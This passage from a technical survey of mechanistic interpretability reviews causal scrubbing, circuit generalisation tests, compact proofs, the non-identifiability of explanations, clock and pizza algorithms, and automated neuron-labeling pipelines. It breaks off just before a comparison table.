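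Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test in 2022, in *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The experimenter keeps the value of every variable in the hypothesis, randomises everything else about the activations, and checks whether the network still does its task.

Suppose we hypothesize that part A of a network computes whether the first of three numbers is above 3. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other shouldn't make the network perform worse. If it does, A must also be passing on something else that the network uses.

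Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at the same time:

1. Choose a reference input. Its correct answer is the one the network has to give.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, randomly choose another input on which the part's variable has the same value.
3. Build that part's activation from the parts that feed into it. Choose an input for each of these in the same way, now matching the input from step 2.
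4. For parts that don't matter under the hypothesis, use activations from a random input.
5. Calculate the loss on the reference input's correct answer, and average this over many reference inputs.

If one part feeds several others, each route gets its own input. A single run testing the most detailed hypothesis below mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs.

Redwood Research prefers resampling activations over replacing them with zeros or averages because the claim under test is that a part carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. A resampled activation is one the later layers might normally receive, but it has no connection to the right answer.

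The score is the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, because scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged. A hypothesis that does no better than the baseline scores 0%. Scores can also be negative or above 100%.

### Checking parentheses

The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. From earlier work, they thought it made two checks:

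- The count check: the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- The depth check: reading from the right, there are never more opening than closing parentheses so far.

In their simplest hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count check, head 2.1 carries the result of the depth check, and nothing else that reaches the output matters. The loss was 0.0003 for the intact network, 0.52 after scrubbing, and 4.30 for the baseline, in which the researchers shuffled the correct answers among the strings. The score is therefore (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%.

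| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the source of the count heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Corrected count check, with the depth check split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a correction to how the network measures depth | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
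| Detailed accounts of both checks together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The correction in the second row came from looking at the heads' outputs. The count heads also treated strings such as ")(()" as unbalanced, although their opening and closing brackets are equal in number. The original 88% gave no sign of this mistake because the two versions of the check agree on most strings.

Adding detail to a hypothesis usually lowers its score, because it allows more replacements and so gives each inaccuracy more chances to affect the result. The 77% in the fourth row is an example. The researchers resampled the input to head 2.1 separately at each position, and one stray sign of imbalance was enough to make the network reject a balanced string. Head 0.0 measures the proportion of opening parentheses from each position onwards, but it also pays a little attention to earlier positions, and the researchers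 recovered some of the loss by accounting for this.

More detail can also raise the score without improving the hypothesis. When the researchers split the input at each position into four pieces and resampled these separately, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They attributed the increase to mixing the pieces, which diluted the stray signals, rather than to a better hypothesis.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

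The companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests the usual account of induction, written above as a three-line RASP program, in a language model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks.

If this account is right, the induction head's queries and values should depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys only on the previous-token head. The researchers tested this on web text, at positions where the latest token was one for which induction tends to help. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The hypotheses had to explain this increase of 0.053.

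| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add what first-layer heads typically copy from the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

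The usual account recovers about a third of the loss. The refinements describe more of what the heads do. For example, some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, so their output is nearly the same as if they had attended to the current token itself. The improvement from using three tokens suggests that the induction heads use longer matches, much as Kissane and colleagues later found for head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small.

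The researchers prefer the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%. Leaving four heads unscrubbed preserves their normal behaviour, which improves the score without explaining what they do. The last hypothesis includes a specific claim about three of these heads and scores only five points lower.

### What a partial score means

The 72% score on the parentheses depends heavily on the baseline, and it isn't the share of strings the algorithm handles or the share of the mechanism it describes. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so someone who ignored the strings and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. By the formula above, that would score 87%, more than the detailed hypothesis. If the baseline were 0.57 instead of 4.30, the best hypothesis in the table would fall from 93% to 48%, and the detailed one would score below zero.

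That comparison makes the scrubbed network look a little worse than it is. The network still assigns very high probability to its wrong answers, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. It classifies 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". But the example shows why a percentage of loss recovered means little without its baseline, and why the 86% for induction can't be compared with the 72% for parentheses.

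Interpreting the score also requires knowing how detailed the hypothesis is. The hypothesis "The whole network computes whether the string is balanced" scores 100% without explaining how the network does this.

A detailed hypothesis can score badly even if each of its parts is fairly accurate. In every row of the induction table, the product of the scores for queries, keys and values is within two points of the combined score. For the usual account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 gives 36%, and the measured combined score was 35%. If scores also multiplied this way in larger circuits, ten parts that each recovered 90% would together recover only about 35%.

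A high score can be misleading too. Redwood Research lists several ways in which a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can pass:

- Two variables may almost always agree on the test data. The test then can't tell which one the network uses, as with the two versions of the count check.
- The hypothesis may leave out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing these removes a handicap and can hide the damage from other mistakes.
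- Resampling two related activations separately can cancel out noise that normally hurts the network.

Because the score is an average, improvements on some inputs can also offset damage on others. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would change the result most. That should expose omissions, but it makes an already laborious test longer.

Within these limits, partial scores are useful for comparing hypotheses tested on the same data, against the same baseline and at a similar level of detail. A low score is then fairly strong evidence that a hypothesis omits or misdescribes something the network relies on, but a high score is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right, partly because a different algorithm might score just as well.

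One of the researchers later commented on the post that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored around 95% basically correct, but had no principled way to judge one that scored 50%. They suggested testing whether an explanation is useful, for example for finding inputs that make the model fail. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passes this kind of test because it led to an attack that worked on the full model.

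In the same discussion, an author calls the causal scrubbing results on the indirect-object task "mediocre". Another participant, who wrote their own version of the test, reports that the account of modular addition held up well.

### Prompts that should defeat the indirect-object algorithm

An account can also be tested on inputs that its authors didn't use. Wang and colleagues' algorithm crosses out any name that appears twice, so it gives no answer if both names do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 Small on such prompts:

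- Two mentions of the right answer, Mary: the words "Mary was happy" come after John and Mary go to the store and before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink.
- Three mentions: the same prompt with "Mary sat on a bench." added before the last sentence.

They ran the full model and the published 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of the right answer | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
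|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The written algorithm correctly predicts that repeating Mary's name lowers the model's confidence in Mary. But when both names appear twice, the model still ranks Mary above the other name about 89% of the time, so the algorithm is missing whatever breaks the tie.

More strangely, the circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit, which is to hold everything outside it at an average value. This circuit includes only one route into the duplicate-token heads, from the second "John". It leaves out the routes from the second "Mary" because they were unimportant on the original prompts, which had no second "Mary". With those routes ablated, the circuit can detect only that "John"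 is repeated, so it always suppresses "John", which is the correct name to suppress.

S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The circuit's success on the new prompts therefore comes from isolating the circuit, and a reader who saw only its accuracy would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had generalised.

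Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads in much the same roles, with 10 additional edges when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. These circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.77. The added edges make the circuits worse at the task but closer to the model's behaviour, because the model also partly suppresses "Mary" on these prompts.

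Nainani and colleagues describe this as surprisingly good generalisation. That is fair for the heads and their labels, but the three-step algorithm generalised less well. A better version would need a rule for choosing between two repeated names. As one clue, they found that the model does better when the right answer is the first name in the prompt, and that previous-token head 2.2 responds mostly to whichever name comes first. They leave the rest of the mechanism to future work.

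### Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* tried to describe a step in a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, precisely enough to predict what that step does on altered prompts. Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions by giving a letter from A to D. The researchers studied how it turns the right answer into a letter, but not how it determines which answer is right. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions do little better than chance when they have to give the letter.

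Out of about 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 account for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the right letter. Patching in these 45 from a question with a different answer recovered almost all of the model's performance. This result is still localization, and it covers only the last stage of the circuit.

The "correct letter" heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. To find out how they recognise this letter, the researchers reduced the heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. They then changed the prompts to see what these dimensions encode. The queries and keys seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third item", while the values held the letter itself.

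If the heads relied only on an option's position in the list, they should work just as well when random letters replace A to D, since the positions don't change. But that account only partly explained their behaviour on such prompts. The heads may also rely on the usual letters, or on something that usually accompanies list position. All of these explanations predict the same behaviour on ordinary questions, so a high score on those questions would not have revealed the problem.

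### Proving how accurate a model is

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both rely on samples, and errors can cancel out in an average. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard by using an account of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The proof must assume the worst possible value for whatever the account doesn't cover, whereas an ordinary ablation would use an average or random value.

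They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

A proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the calculation's result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof uses no understanding of how the network works and runs it on all 16.8 million possible inputs.

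| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check attention, copying and the direct path separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple structure of the attention and copying | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing how the network divides up its work makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers that guarantee much more. The 70.2% means that the facts used in the short proof aren't enough to rule out errors on the other 30%, even though the true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. It is not the share of right answers that the mechanism explains.

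A tight guarantee is therefore evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short, just as a high causal-scrubbing score is informative only if the hypothesis is specific. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more knowledge of the mechanism, and that among proofs of the same length, more accurate knowledge led to tighter guarantees.

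The main obstacle is small, patternless errors. The direct path from the input to the output, which bypasses the attention head, hardly affects these networks' answers. But when the researchers simplified that path and bounded the remaining error crudely, the accuracy they could guarantee fell to almost zero. Someone who doesn't know how such errors combine has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. Tiny errors can then add up across components until the proof guarantees nothing, even in these one-layer networks. ARC's standard for its *AlgZoo* networks avoids this worst-case assumption because it requires a good estimate of accuracy instead of a guarantee.

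## When different algorithms pass the same tests

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test one algorithm at a time, so another algorithm that makes the same predictions on the tested inputs would score just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data could determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, and found that in very small networks they almost never are.

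Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that describing it in more or less detail gives other interpretations. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or on where the network carries it out.

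### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search for explanations exhaustively, from two directions:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those with perfect accuracy. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed the logic gates that fit its activations.
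- Starting from algorithms, they took two logical formulas for XOR and tried to match the intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons. They kept the matches with a perfect interchange-intervention score.

The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

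One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron's activation is continuous, while a logic gate outputs 0 or 1, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the activation counts as 1. In a circuit from another XOR network, one neuron is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when they differ. With a threshold of 0.777, this neuron represents "the inputs aren't both 1", an intermediate step, but with a threshold of 0.987 it already represents the final answer. Both interpretations are consistent with the rest of the circuit.

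That circuit has 24 valid interpretations, but many differ only in the name of a gate. For example, "OR" and "copy the first signal" disagree only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens at that neuron. If interpretations count as different only when they give some neuron a different value on an actual input, six remain. The totals therefore probably overstate how many different algorithms fit, though six is still too many for anyone who wants to know how the network computes XOR. The circuit search also did not cover gates spread over several neurons, which would add candidates.

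When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, so large models that learn many tasks might have fewer explanations per task than their size suggests. Choosing the simplest explanation still didn't narrow the candidates to one.

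### The same question in language models

We can expect a language model to have many circuits for the same task, although nobody can enumerate them all. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible sets of edges grows so quickly with a model's size that many sets must add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, the small differences don't change the prediction.

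It is less clear whether several circuits mean several algorithms. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that changing the statistics of the prompts produced circuits with different edges that were functionally interchangeable, so one written algorithm could describe them all. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and its circuits were not interchangeable. Both results can be right because the studies varied different things, but a researcher who runs one search with one group of settings can't tell whether other circuits would be interchangeable with the one they found.

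*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the exhaustive search in real models. In language models from three families, it takes a small group of neurons that someone might present as the explanation of a model's answer and tests every subset. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

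Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone needs a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Two explanations that work equally well may be no problem for someone who only wants to predict or steer a model, but they are a problem for someone who wants to say how the model reached its answer, or to predict its behaviour on inputs where the explanations disagree.

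### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Testing an algorithm's intermediate variables should narrow the choice, but the result depends on how freely the experimenter may search for them. Distributed alignment search learns an alignment map, which it applies to a layer's activations before an interchange intervention and reverses afterwards. The map is usually linear and does little more than rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, some map aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, provided that:

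- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, each activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can use both inputs to determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, then choose an activation that makes the network output the same thing. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the assumption almost certainly holds for randomly initialised transformers.

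The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. In one experiment, the algorithm stored the first of four inputs and did everything else in a single step. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples, but with 1.28 million it did little better than guessing.

Their experiment with untrained language models shows that the problem also arises in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects against Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. With a non-linear map, it matched the untrained models on 100% of interventions, although models with random weights can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

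The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. They could still align it with the trained model, perfectly using a non-linear map and fairly well using a linear one. So the untrained model's original alignment probably depended on the map learning facts about particular names.

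### What a linear map can and cannot settle

The obvious reply to the theorem is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, its score with a linear map rose roughly in step with its accuracy, while its score with the most flexible map stayed close to 100% throughout.

A better test uses networks whose algorithm is known. The formulas "P and Q, or Q and R" and "Q, and either P or R" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to store the first formula's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's there. With linear maps, the right formula scored almost perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, the two formulas scored the same or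 nearly the same.

This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish two algorithms when the network stores the variables linearly. But the training forced these networks to store each variable in its own neurons, so the experiment can't show that ordinary networks do the same. On the indirect-object task, scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task.

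Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should restrict the map to linear functions if they have reason to believe that the model stores the relevant variable linearly. One general reason to expect this in transformers is that attention heads and MLP blocks read the residual stream through matrices, so they can directly use a variable that lies along a few directions. A variable that takes an eight-layer network to extract may be present without the model using it. This makes linear storage a sensible default, but it doesn't prove that any given variable is stored linearly, because later layers are non-linear too.

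A restriction can also apply to where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish this location. It therefore requires each variable to have its own block of coordinates, and changes to that block to match changes to the variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) addresses the related risk that an alignment succeeds through spurious pathways.

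### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, researchers found a rival algorithm by training a slightly different network. Nanda and colleagues' network places numbers on circles and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and the version with its attention fixed at a constant value also had circular embeddings and perfect accuracy, but it used another method:

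1. It places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as the clock does, at the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint is
$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$
For a given sum, all midpoints lie on one line through the centre.
3. It determines which line the midpoint is on. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, the network can double the half-angle using only absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily.

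The points near each line form a pair of opposite slices, hence "pizza". The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$, which is easier with normal attention. The logits for a candidate answer $c$ also differ:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

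Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithm. They measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be low for a pizza network. They also compared the effects of small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. These effects should be the same in a pizza network, because it uses only the average of the two embeddings.

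| Measurement | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variation at the same $a-b$ | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two effects | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When only a single circle was kept in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a researcher who had tested only the clock might have thought it was a decent but incomplete account.

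The discovery limits the scope of Nanda and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it, since the network with normal attention does behave like a clock. Zhong and colleagues found a fairly sharp transition between the two algorithms that depended on attention strength and network width, with some possible hybrids. Many networks fit neither description. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% met their strict standard for circular embeddings, and they left the rest for future study.

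The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both algorithms as versions of one. In its account, neurons in both kinds of network respond to numbers at roughly even intervals. In one group of pizza neurons, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers 4 above and below it. Each group narrows down the answer, and groups with different intervals together identify it, much as the Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. The evidence for a shared algorithm is that pizza neurons look almost identical to simpler neurons once the inputs are relabelled.

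*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version. A pair of angles is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and adding the angles maps the torus to a circle. Under this hypothesis, clock and pizza networks would compute the same map through different intermediate representations. These shared descriptions are compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements because they are more abstract than the clock and pizza algorithms. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which of the two algorithms it uses.

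### Networks that multiply group elements

A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects ($S_5$). Modular addition is a simple case. In some groups the order matters, so $ab$ and $ba$ can differ. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses representations to explain networks trained to combine group elements. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements.

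Their own results did not rule out another explanation. The representations explained 95% to 99% of the variance in the logits of networks trained on modular addition, but only 46% to 68% for networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon. In one $S_5$ network, they explained 99.9% of the variance in the input embeddings but only 59% of the variance in the logits.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analysed the circuits of one-layer networks trained on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and concluded that the networks use cosets, equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For example, the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset of $S_5$.

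The two accounts are easy to confuse. One can write a rearrangement of five objects as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, in which one entry is 1 exactly when object 1 moves to place 3. The rearrangements that make this move form a coset, so a neuron that detects the coset would also match a representation perfectly. To tell the two accounts apart, one has to check whether a neuron's activation is constant within each coset, which a general mixture of matrix entries wouldn't be. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained a network on rearrangements of four objects with a method that encourages modular structure. One of its nine active neurons distinguished even from odd rearrangements, and the others corresponded to subgroups or cosets, though ordinary training may not separate the neurons this cleanly.

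Stander and colleagues warn that the first evidence for a circuit's role is only observational, and that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later presented a third account that aims to unify the explanations and verify the result.

### Checks before settling on one algorithm

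1. State at least one rival algorithm before testing, including its intermediate variables. "The network adds correctly and has circular embeddings" fits both the clock and the pizza.
2. Look for inputs on which the rivals differ. If their final answers always agree, compare something inside the network, such as how the logits vary with $a-b$ or what happens after swapping a variable that only one algorithm has.
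3. Choose the kind of alignment map in advance and give a reason for it. Run the same search for the rival algorithm and on an untrained copy of the network. If these score just as well, the map is probably doing the work.
4. Hold out names, numbers or whole templates, not just sentences. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, new sentences with familiar names missed the problem that new names revealed.
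5. Repeat the circuit search with other reasonable settings and with equivalent examples, which *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns can change the circuit substantially. If the resulting circuits can't replace one another, report the algorithm as an account of one circuit, not of the model.

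## Generating role labels automatically

A new prompt usually means labeling a new set of components, which can take hours by hand, so several groups have built pipelines that write the labels. In these pipelines, people choose the experiments in advance, and a language model or a formula turns the results into labels. Agents that design their own experiments are a separate approach.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

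Most of these pipelines build on a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It uses one language model as an explainer and another as a simulator:

1. Run the model under study on a large amount of text and collect the passages where a neuron is most active.
2. Show the explainer these passages with the neuron's activation at each token, and have it write a short description.
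3. Show the simulator the description and some passages without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the description's score.

Because scoring needs no human judge, researchers can generate many descriptions of the same neuron and keep the best. But more than one description can score highly. Suppose a neuron's activations on the six words of "She moved from Dallas to Paris" are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 4. From the description "cities", a simulator might predict 10 for both Dallas and Paris, and from "cities in Texas", 10 for Dallas only. Both descriptions would score about 0.90. More text would help to separate them if it included the right cities. The original score also measures only how well a description predicts when the neuron is active, not what the neuron does to the output.

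### Labels from weights

Some labels need no collection of text. Wang and colleagues' copy score and Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads already work largely from a head's weights, but each looks for one function. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, generalised the idea to any relation that someone can write down as pairs of tokens, such as countries and their capitals. They multiply the head's output-value matrix by the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits:

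$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

Each column of $M$ corresponds to a token that the head might attend to, and its entries show how much the head would then raise the logit of each output token. A head scores high on the country-to-capital relation if, for most countries, the capital ranks near the top of the country's column. A language model can also generate a description of what a head's strongest input-output token pairs have in common.

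The label describes what the head writes but not where it attends. It also depends on the residual stream at each position holding little more than the token there, an assumption that becomes less reliable in later layers.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) labels transcoder features from weights with a method called WeightLens. For each feature, WeightLens finds the tokens whose embeddings match the feature's input direction unusually well. It adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that connect unusually strongly to this one. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

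WeightLens gave a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. A language model rated these descriptions about as good as ones based on activations, or better. The features that WeightLens can't describe mostly depend on context, and they are common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Activation-based descriptions of those features were also poor.

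### Finding what caused a feature to activate

The token where a feature is active is often not the token that caused the activation. The companion method, CircuitLens, looks for the cause. For a feature active at position $t$, the contribution of an earlier position $s$ through one attention head is

$$A_{ts}\; f^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_s,$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention from $t$ to $s$, $x_s$ is the residual stream at $s$, and $f$ is the direction the feature reads. CircuitLens keeps the tokens with unusually large contributions, hides the rest of the passage, and gives what remains to an explainer.

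One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was active on various nouns with no clear pattern. The tokens that contributed to its activation were words like "the", "this" and "former", so the feature seems to respond to things the text has already identified. CircuitLens can also trace which of the next 15 generated tokens a feature helped to produce. A feature in layer 21 was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helped to produce phrases such as "based on".

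A feature may be active for several reasons, so CircuitLens groups the example passages by which heads and earlier features contributed to the activation. It describes each group separately, then merges the descriptions. In layer 7, it found an average of 4.5 groups per feature, compared with 1.05 in layer 0. Keeping the group descriptions separate would give a list of roles with some evidence about when each applies.

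CircuitLens produced far fewer descriptions with very low clarity scores than methods that use only activations did. All the methods did badly when tested on whether changing a feature affects the output as its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect by itself. They suggest testing groups of features instead.

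### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process from tracing to labelled groups. They start with attribution graphs of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and give each neuron an attribution profile on every prompt. If $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the vector for input token $i$, and $z_j$ the logit of candidate answer $j$, the profile consists of two lists:

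$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}.$$

The first list estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token. The second estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate answer, including answers the model didn't give.

Arora and colleagues have a good reason for not relying on the text around the token where a neuron is active. In a random sample of 128 neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. But the profiles are computed from gradients that don't pass through the attention heads' queries and keys, so they can't show why a head attended to the token that mattered.

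ADAG then measures how similar two neurons are. On each prompt where both appear, it takes the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $c$, and sets negative values to zero. It combines them with the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{2ac}{a+c},$$

and averages the result over those prompts. The harmonic mean is low if either similarity is low. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, for example, $S$ is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of zero, so they are unlikely to end up in the same group.

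Neurons that never appear on the same prompt also get zero, even if they have the same role. This is a drawback for roles like "say 'during'", which different features had on different prompts in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments.

The next step is spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as points in a network, with $S$ as the strength of each link, and calculates

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2},$$

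where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total link strength. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a few coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into $k$ groups.

Arora and colleagues choose the number of groups, $k$, by hand. They measured cohesion with the silhouette score, which compares how well each neuron fits its own group and the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means a typical neuron fits both about equally well. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. This is better than standard clustering of the raw profiles, which scored between −0.18 and 0.02 and often put neurons with opposite effects together. But ADAG's scores are still low, so the borders between its groups depend partly on the algorithm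 and the choice of $k$.

### Comparing the labels with an expert's

To label a group of neurons, ADAG averages their profiles and runs the explainer and simulator twice, once for inputs and once for output effects. It uses versions of Llama 8B trained for these two jobs for inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for output effects. It keeps the descriptions with the highest correlations, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses them into a label of a few words.

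The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer, and the simulator scored both. The averages below cover all eight groups:

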